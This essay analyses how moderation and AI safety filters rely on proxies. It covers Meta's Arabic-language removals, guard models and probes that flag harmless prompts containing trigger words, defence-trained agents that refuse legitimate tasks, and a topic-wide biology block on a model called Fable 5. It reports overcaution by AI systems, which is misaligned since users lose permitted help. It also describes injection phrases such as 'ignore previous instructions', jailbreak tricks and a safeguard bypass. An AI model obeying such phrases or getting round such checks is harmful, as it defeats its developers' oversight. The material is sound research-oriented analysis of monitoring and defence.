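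The test was harsh in some respects. The community members had to assume that a post's author belonged to the group, which a moderation system often cannot know from the post. LlamaGuard 3 outputs only whether a post is unsafe and in which category, so Chance and Chang counted every post it labeled unsafe as labeled derogatory, although the label might have been for sexual content instead. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, were also well behind the best available by late 2026. The audit shows that giving a language model a written policy is not enough to solve the problem, though stronger models may do better.

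Old classifiers can also pass their errors on to new models by filtering the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to train language models. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. When a filter mistakes the dialect for abuse, it removes harmless examples that could have helped the next model tell the two apart.

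### The Al-Aqsa hashtag

Platforms also keep lists of forbidden names, which are cruder than classifiers. On 7 May 2021 Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Islam's third-holiest site, during prayers. In the following days, as the conflict escalated into rocket attacks and airstrikes, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. BuzzFeed News, which saw employees' internal messages, reported that Instagram had also removed posts because its moderation system associated the mosque with a label meant for terrorist organisations.

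The consultancy BSR, which later reviewed Meta's conduct during the crisis, found that a worker in Meta's outsourced services had added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying names from an updated US Treasury list. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group named after the mosque. Meta lacked the oversight to catch the error. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published an explanation the next day.

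Other removals are harder to explain. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that Instagram had taken down a user's photograph of a building. The caption said only that the building was the user's family home before Israeli missiles struck it, and that the family had three apartments there.

Meta commissioned the BSR review after its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent investigation of bias. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis. The classifier therefore seems to have caught real incitement as well as silencing innocent people. Meta also removed some harmless posts by Israelis and left up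 some praise of Hamas in Arabic.

BSR found no sign of intentional bias but several sources of unintentional bias. Meta based its lists of terrorist organisations on US lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could hardly discuss local politics without mentioning a listed organisation. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because they learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not understand it well.

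The data were too poor for BSR to publish error rates. Nobody knew how often posts in each language broke the rules, so a higher removal rate for Arabic would not prove bias on its own. The individual cases of wrongful removal are stronger evidence. A wrongful removal also left a strike on the user's account, which stayed unless the user appealed.

Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four it had completed by the time the review came out. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. It has dropped plans to explain strikes in more detail and to track hate speech by targeted group, citing other priorities.

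### The rule on "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of terrorism, war and natural disasters, and as a personal name. Until 2024, Meta removed every post it found that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it presumed the word was praise. It made no exception for news reports or condemnation. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

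The Board's opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, gives examples of posts the rule would remove, such as a complaint about the state of a local road whose name contains “shaheed” and the name of a listed person. Meta acknowledged that it was removing harmless speech. It had been reconsidering the rule since 2020 without reaching agreement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

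In March 2024 the Board recommended ending the blanket ban. It had commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and only two supported Hamas. The study is limited as evidence against the ban because the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and nearly all of those mentioned no listed person or organisation, so the ban did not apply to them. It does show that the word alone is very poor evidence of support for terrorism.

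A minority of the Board disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which may attract recruits. Others preferred caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, submitted evidence to the Board and criticised its conclusion. The Board found no research showing that the word causes violence, although individual attackers have expressed a desire for martyrdom.

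Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) records that Meta accepted the recommendation in July 2024. Meta now removes a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation can stay up.

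The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) measures the effect as a 19.5% rise in the number of posts per day that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views, comparing March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. If the 31,498 posts the Board collected cover every day of both periods, the number rose from roughly 72 a day to 86.

The new rule probably contributed, but the comparison has no control group. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, which would have increased the use of the word under any rule. The figure also does not show how many of the additional posts were harmless and how many glorified violence.

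### What speed and scale justify

Meta's main argument for the old rule was that reviewers and software can apply a simple rule consistently to a very large number of posts. Judging context takes time and causes mistakes of its own. If a post calls a listed person "shaheed" and shows that person holding a gun, a reviewer may struggle to tell whether it is a neutral news report. Emergencies make this harder. On peak days in May 2021, Meta had up to ten times its usual number of cases and too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew.

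This is a good argument for using words to decide which comments to review first. Reviewers who read the 500 comments containing "gay" in the earlier table would find 288 toxic ones, compared with 48 in a random 500, and could leave the 212 harmless ones up.

This is a much weaker argument for removing posts because of a single word. Before changing the "shaheed" rule, Meta tested the change on a sample of real posts and found that the three signals, together with its other rules, caught the most potentially harmful content. Looking for a weapon in a picture is still a simple rule, but it adds a second piece of evidence. Having a second person check additions to the hashtag list would have taken little time and could have prevented much of the confusion.

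Meta trains its classifiers on its reviewers' decisions, and for years reviewers had to mark every use of "shaheed" for a listed person as a violation. Unless Meta corrects or discards those labels, its classifiers may keep treating the word the same way even though the rule has changed. Meta sends reviewers the kinds of posts that its classifiers handle badly, which should correct some of the errors. But it has declined to publish the classifiers' accuracy by language, so outsiders cannot check whether this works. The digital rights group SMEX says Meta also still refuses to disclose which people and organisations are on its list and which terms it bans completely.

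## Prompt filters and agent monitors: trigger words read as attacks

AI developers screen chatbot prompts much as platforms screen posts. They look for harmful requests, such as asking for instructions for a bomb, and for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a prompt, or in a document the model will read, so that the model follows them. Both kinds of attack have a typical vocabulary, which classifiers learn from examples, just as moderation classifiers learn identity words.

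Two kinds of detector are common. A guard model is a separate language model that reads the prompt, and often the reply too, and labels it safe or unsafe. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads. Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot has to compute those numbers anyway. If a model represents harmfulness internally, a probe might also detect it directly, without relying on vocabulary.

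### What probes learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this idea on seven open models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the final layer's activations for the last token (a word or part of one), where the model has combined information from the whole prompt. They used these activations to train probes with a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts held back from the same collections.

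The probes did far worse on new collections, mainly because they missed attacks. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%. On Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, they wrongly flagged between 5% and 21%. One probe on the larger Gemma model missed every request in HarmBench. That is much worse than guessing, so the probe had probably learned to recognise one particular collection of harmful requests and treated nearly everything else as harmless.

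A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell the collections apart, though the probes may not have relied on it. To find out what the probes did use, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form as well. The table gives the accuracy of three probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, a harmless collection.

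| Model | Original requests | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Gemma probe flagged about three-quarters of the harmless requests when they kept the form of harmful ones, but only 17% after they were paraphrased. The probe relied on phrasing more than on any single alarming word.

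The test was harsh, though, because the rewritten requests were altered copies of those in the training collection and shared most of their words with known attacks. GPT-4o also had instructions to choose similar-looking replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which must have made some of the copies very odd. Paraphrasing removed the odd wording along with the form, which may explain part of the recovery. The 5% to 21% rate on Dolly is a better guide to how often these probes would flag ordinary requests.

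Single words could also trigger the probes. Wang and colleagues ran the probes on XSTest's harmless questions, which sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them.

Using activations from other layers or replacing the support vector machine with other algorithms made little difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in probing. Their experiments don't establish that, because they trained each probe on only one collection of harmful requests. A developer could train a probe on many collections and include harmless requests of the same form. The models evidently contain the information a better probe would need. When the researchers asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers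 did not report this test for the rewritten requests or XSTest, so models asked directly might still flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

### Guard models and NotInject

Guard models have a similar weakness, which *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) traces to their training. A guard model usually learns to produce only a one-word verdict. It can learn to do this from any feature that separates the safe training examples from the unsafe ones, and nothing in the training requires it to account for the rest of the prompt.

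*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of whether prompt filters mistake harmless prompts for attacks because they contain trigger words. The researchers compared prompt injections with ordinary prompts and picked out words that were much more frequent in the injections. After discarding unsuitable words, they had 113 left. They then used language models to write harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these words, so any prompt a filter flags is a false positive. For example, a prompt might read, "Is it safe to ignore the previous draft of the contract?"

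Lek and colleagues ran eight guard models on it, including their own, LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
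| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers only 113 prompts, so Granite's rates correspond to 2, 6 and 12 mistakes. A score of zero in one column is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%. Even so, Granite's error rate clearly rose with the number of trigger words, while most of the others' rates hardly rose.

Filters built specifically to catch prompt injection did much worse. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the 113 prompts with three trigger words, then again with those words removed.

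| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that trigger words cause the refusals. This is right for PromptGuard2 and ProtectAIv2, since removing the words eliminated most of their false positives. It is mostly wrong for LakeraGuard, which still flagged 47.7% of the prompts without the words, so something else about those prompts, perhaps their subject or style, must have caused the flags. Deepset and FMOPS flag about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so they are nearly useless as filters whatever the cause.

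The two tables differ because the eight guard models check mainly for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, and "ignore" is not a typical word in a request for violence. A fairer test of their reliance on words uses words associated with harmful content, as PHTest does with harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of PHTest's prompts, and the smaller version of Granite flagged 72%. A low score on NotInject therefore shows only that a guard model isn't triggered by one particular list of words.

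### The cost in missed attacks

A guard model can avoid false positives by flagging very little, so the next table compares false positives on PHTest with the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on six other sets of prompts and replies from the tests by Lek and colleagues.

| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 2% | 36% |
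| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 78% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 20% | 83% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian, 5 billion | 27% | 82% |

ShieldGemma seldom flagged harmless text for its alarming words, but it was also poor at detecting harmful text. On one set of chatbot replies its F1 score was 28%, which means it caught only about 16% of the harmful replies if all its flags were correct. The threshold is part of the problem, because the smallest version of ShieldGemma ranks harmful replies fairly well but seldom scores them above 50%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless text.

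LLaDA-Guard does better on both counts than most of its rivals. It matches WildGuard's F1 score with about half as many false positives on PHTest, so a developer can reduce reliance on alarming words without missing more harm overall. Its method is close to the odds form of Bayes' rule. It hides some of the words in a prompt and estimates how probable they would be if the prompt were unsafe, and how probable if it were safe. The score is

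score = log(probability of the words if unsafe) − log(probability of the words if safe)

and the guard flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Suppose "kill" is five times as likely in an unsafe prompt as in a safe one, while "mosquito" after "kill" is 20 times as likely in a safe one. Together they multiply the odds by 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Starting from even odds, as LLaDA-Guard does, the probability that the prompt is unsafe is 20%. A guard that has learned only to produce a verdict could ignore "mosquito" and still do well in training.

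LLaDA-Guard requires extra computation because, by default, it scores three samples of hidden words under each label, or six estimates per verdict. It also did worse than WildGuard on XSTest, with an F1 score of 89% against 95%, so the improvement does not hold everywhere.

But developers also want guard models to be fast. GLiGuard, a guard model from Fastino Labs, has only 0.3 billion parameters and handles up to 16 times as many prompts per second as an 8-billion-parameter rival. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work. The model also predicts the type of harm and the type of trick a prompt uses, and either prediction can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". When they turned both overrides on, its F1 score rose by 5.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts but fell by 6.1 points on a set with many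 borderline ones, a drop they attribute to false positives. They kept only the override for type of harm.

Some guards also judge a reply by the prompt it answers. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely rose for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. The error is easy to avoid, but a guard that makes it may block a chatbot's safe answer to a harmful request.

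New guard models can inherit such errors from their training data. GLiGuard and LLaDA-Guard were both trained partly on WildGuard's published training examples, and GPT-4.1 supplied GLiGuard's labels for types of harm. Researchers also use guard models to grade other systems, and such a test would not reveal mistakes that the guard model and the tested system share.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a way to find such shortcuts without a list of suspicious words. A language model proposes patterns in the training text, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Because a classifier may ignore a correlation in its training data, the method then removes the pattern from a text while keeping its meaning, and measures whether the classifier's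 prediction changes. Of ten patterns associated with labels in a collection of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on only six. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on examples balanced by pattern. For toxic comments, this worked as well as balancing by hand-labelled demographic group, which earlier corrections for identity words had needed.

### How defence training damages agents

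Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. This matters most for agents, which use tools such as email and file search to carry out tasks in several steps, because a document they open may contain an attacker's instructions. StruQ trains a model to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it reads, and SecAlign trains it to prefer replies that follow the user's instructions over replies that obey injected ones.

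The training examples are either ordinary prompts or attacks. In the attacks, the injected instruction tends to appear late in the text and to use stock phrases like "ignore previous instructions". If position and wording predict the label more reliably than meaning does, the model can reduce its training error most easily by rejecting anything that comes late or contains those phrases.

To test for this, Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. A Llama-3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. When given five questions in a row, a Mistral model trained with StruQ became less likely to answer the later ones.

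Such a refusal is a mistake if the user typed both questions, but not if the second came from a web page, because an agent should not follow instructions from a web page, even harmless ones. A question's position in the prompt is a proxy for who wrote it, and this proxy fails when users write long prompts. A marker that reliably separates the user's words from retrieved text would show directly whether the user wrote the question.

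In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how much useful work is lost. They gave agents 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, with up to ten steps each, and added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the text the agents' tools returned.

| Agent | Failed at the first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 3% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 77% | 80.4% |
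| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 47% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1 with Meta SecAlign | 5% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2% | 50.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 76% | 14.4% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 46% | 1.0% |

The losses are severe, but trigger words cannot explain the first-step failures, because the agents had not yet opened any document. Most of StruQ's first-step failures were garbled commands, while SecAlign's agents refused to use the tools. One of them, asked to find a quarterly report, replied that it could not access files. The training had damaged the agents' general ability to act, as well as making them suspicious of certain words. The completion rate and the share of tasks that ran out of steps always add up to 100%, so "completed" may mean only that the agent stopped in time. If so, every agent in the table could have done less correct work than its completion rate suggests.

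Li and Zhao tested the effect of trigger words with 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The undefended Llama-3 model refused none of them, while the StruQ version refused 70.5% and the SecAlign version 24.6%. The defended models also refused fewer of the 289 attacks (37.4% and 26.7%) than the undefended model did (82.7%). Many of those attacks avoided the usual vocabulary, for instance by encoding the instruction or presenting it as research for a novel. Li and Zhao designed the set to expose these weaknesses, so the figures show that the shortcuts exist but don't measure how often users would run into them.

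Meta's version of SecAlign lost almost no useful work, so a defence can leave an agent usable. Li and Zhao report that it refused only 0.2% of harmless texts. That figure must come from a set of more than 61, because one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%. However, SecAlign let through 53.4% of direct harmful requests without familiar jailbreak words, compared with only 2.8% of attempts to remove its restrictions, which tend to use such words. All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial agents, which may recover from a false alarm more easily.

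### Flagging agents by their neighbours

When several agents work together, a monitor can also judge each of them by the agents it communicates with. One compromised agent may persuade others to repeat a false answer or pass on a malicious instruction. G-Safeguard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced, looks for such agents after every round of conversation. It represents the agents as points in a network and their messages as links. A graph neural network then computes

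suspicion of an agent = f(what it has said, what the agents that write to it have said, the messages between them)

where the network learns the function f from simulated conversations with known attackers. Unlike plain label propagation, this takes an agent's own words into account. If the suspicion is high enough, G-Safeguard cuts the agent's outgoing links, so that it can still receive messages but no longer send any.

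Links are more informative here than in most of the cases so far, because a message can cause the agent that receives it to go wrong. In one test, agents built on DeepSeek-V3 discussed common-sense questions while some of them argued for false answers. At the start, 24% of the agents' answers were wrong or malicious. After three rounds, the share was 76% without G-Safeguard and 32% with it. In a system of 65 agents, the final share was 51% without G-Safeguard and 12% with it.

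G-Safeguard did not always help. When attackers tried to spread malicious tool instructions among agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, bad behaviour was more common with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts (for example, 25% against 17% in a star-shaped one). This may be because the monitor silenced honest agents that would have resisted the attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues give no false positive rate for harmless agents, so their results cannot confirm or rule this out. They report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy in a realistic setting where agents had different roles. This could be the share of attackers it caught, which wouldn't show how often it flagged their harmless neighbours. It could also be the share of all agents it classified correctly, but that would be unimpressive, because a monitor that never flagged anyone would score 87.5%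 in a group of eight with one attacker.

Later tests by other researchers gave different results for G-Safeguard. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports an AUC between 95% and 100%. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports 91% to 94% in synchronous systems, where agents proceed in step, and also reports false positives. In those systems, G-Safeguard caught about 80% of malicious agents but flagged 20% to 26% of harmless ones. In asynchronous systems, where agents do not wait for one another, it caught 49% to 55% of malicious agents and flagged 45% to 50% of harmless ones. At that threshold, a flag is almost no evidence that an agent is malicious. The results varied a lot from run to run, and the paper proposes a competing method, so its tests may not show G-Safeguard at its best.

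At a realistic base rate, most of the agents flagged would be harmless even with G-Safeguard's result, the best in that study, of 82% recall and a 20% false positive rate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and ten are compromised. G-Safeguard would flag about eight compromised agents and 198 harmless ones, a precision of 4%. If the company cut off every flagged agent, it would lose about a fifth of its agents and, as with banned accounts, would be unable to see which ones were harmless.

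Some monitors make the opposite assumption about neighbours and look for agents that differ from those around them. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding* compares its method with several that need no labelled attackers, and *SAIGuard* (2026) describes two such methods, PREM and TAM, that do this. The approach works while most agents are honest, but if an attacker has already persuaded five agents out of six, the agent that differs is the one that still has the correct answer.

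*INFA-Guard* (2026) separates attackers from infected agents, which were harmless until an attacker misled them. This is an improvement, since an infected agent may only need correcting. However, when a harmless agent's estimated probability of infection rises sharply, INFA-Guard looks for the source and labels that agent's most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected. If an agent changes its answer because a neighbour pointed out a mistake, that neighbour could therefore become a suspect.

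Agents also fail without being attacked, for example by working from an outdated file. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that evaluations of G-Safeguard and similar monitors concentrate on planted attacks, and that none of those it reviews focuses on accidental failures. An agent that keeps passing on last month's prices could look much like one spreading false information on purpose, and other agents would repeat the error in either case.

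## Claude Fable 5: blocking requests by topic

The guard models described above flag harmless prompts by accident because training has made them too sensitive to certain words. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately accepted such errors by blocking nearly all biology requests, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users.

Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public, and the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organisations. Classifiers check Fable requests for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this would happen for most requests related to biology and chemistry.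 The association-based proxy is the subject of the request. Anyone developing a biological weapon would probably need to ask about viruses, though asking about them is not a hostile act.

### Why Anthropic blocked a whole subject

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic went further because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at practical science. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams led by general biologists produced better plans than any of the three teams led by specialists. Six teams are too few to measure the effect, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which would also help an attacker. Anthropic judged that the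 model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

Intent is also hard to infer from a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker could ask the same questions as these scientists, and a sophisticated one would do so deliberately, so even a classifier that understood the text perfectly could not always tell attackers from scientists.

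Anthropic therefore added a safety margin of requests that it considers very likely harmless but blocks anyway, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier release. A margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock some requests in the margin without reaching the dangerous ones beyond it.

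How wide the margin should be depends on what each kind of error costs. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a developer should block a request if

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability that the request is harmful. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the blocked requests could then be harmless, and the policy could still be right. This is a strong argument in biology, where a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. But the relevant cost of a miss is only the extra help that an attacker gets from Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.8 and other sources, and nobody can measure that precisely.

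Anthropic could also have refined the classifiers before launch, which it says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with a broad block let people in other fields use Fable 5, and let Anthropic sell it, about two months before the company had a more precise biology classifier.

### What the 5% average hides

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes the requests that Anthropic most wanted to block, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about biology. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, the classifiers could interrupt nearly all of those and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

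| Subject | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 970 | 1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,820 | 3.8% |

The average is below 5%, but a biologist would get the weaker model in 19 sessions out of 20.

Results from the testing company Vals AI show the same effect. The company first let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The article puts the refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions at nearly 100%, while Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says only that it was high.

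Other evaluators reported very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. The tests cover different mixes of subjects, so a user can't use either figure to predict how often their own requests will be blocked.

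The largest test by subject is *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the universities of Georgia and Illinois put 6,845 questions to the model.

| Type of question | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| Findings of research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
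| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text only | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Fable 5's blocking was uneven even within medicine. Based on Okonkwo and colleagues' figures, it refused about 30% of the questions from the first step of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, but about 3% of those from later steps.

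The rare-disease questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten most likely diagnoses, a task with no obvious use in making a weapon. When the researchers reworded the 1,115 refused questions, Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of those from a collection made up largely of inherited metabolic disorders in children, but 48.8% of those from another collection, where it answered mostly cases of autoimmune disease in adults. (The paper attributes these percentages to the original wording, but the percentages for all the collections together imply 1,011 refusals, which matches the second run.) Fable 5 also treated cases of the same disease differently, answering two cases of Marfan syndrome and refusing a third.

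Okonkwo and colleagues were surprised that Opus 4.8 never took over the questions Fable 5 refused. According to the system card, this is because developers who connect their own software to the model have to switch the fallback on, whereas in Anthropic's apps it happens automatically. For ordinary users, a false alarm therefore usually meant a worse answer instead of no answer, and sometimes the answer was only slightly worse. Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of the licensing questions right, compared with 96.6% for Fable 5 on those it answered.

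*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which has no named author, reports a much smaller test of 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They also blocked nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

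The test is good evidence that the classifiers blocked most school biology, because 15 blocks out of 15 questions would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 80%. It is weak evidence that they blocked school biology more often than virology, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two rates were equal. The author also took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. The computer security result is weak evidence about the cybersecurity classifier, because Anthropic had trained it mainly on long tasks performed by agents, not on exam questions.

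Some blocks had no visible connection with the request. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, who said that nearly every session switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which the only input was "hello!" Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, says the classifiers also check stored memory, files and search results. Stored text about Famulare's work might explain the switch, which would mean the classifier was in effect reacting to his profession, but he said that no files or other project content had been loaded.

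### Unequal penalties for misses and false alarms

A miss can have serious consequences for a developer even if it does little harm. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

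According to Anthropic, the bypass had worked only on borderline requests covered by the safety margin. Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but did not say how many more.

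A false alarm could not have shut the product down for 19 days. Programmers whose harmless requests are blocked can complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they bear most of the harm. Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any output, so some users pay for harmless requests it blocked by mistake. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

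Unequal penalties like these can entrench a proxy. Anyone who proposes a narrower margin risks being blamed for the next miss, whereas someone who keeps the current margin is unlikely to be blamed for any particular false alarm. In the formula above, the penalty for a miss rises from the actual harm to that harm plus the developer's loss from a government-ordered shutdown, so the developer blocks requests that are even less likely to be harmful.

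Users can object to a block only if they know that it has occurred. Anthropic originally downgraded some requests about AI development without telling the user, so users who received poor answers would not have known that a classifier was responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that researchers found this practice in the system card and objected. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such downgrade visible.

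### What the August revision revealed

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to allow and what to block, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with most everyday health questions and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

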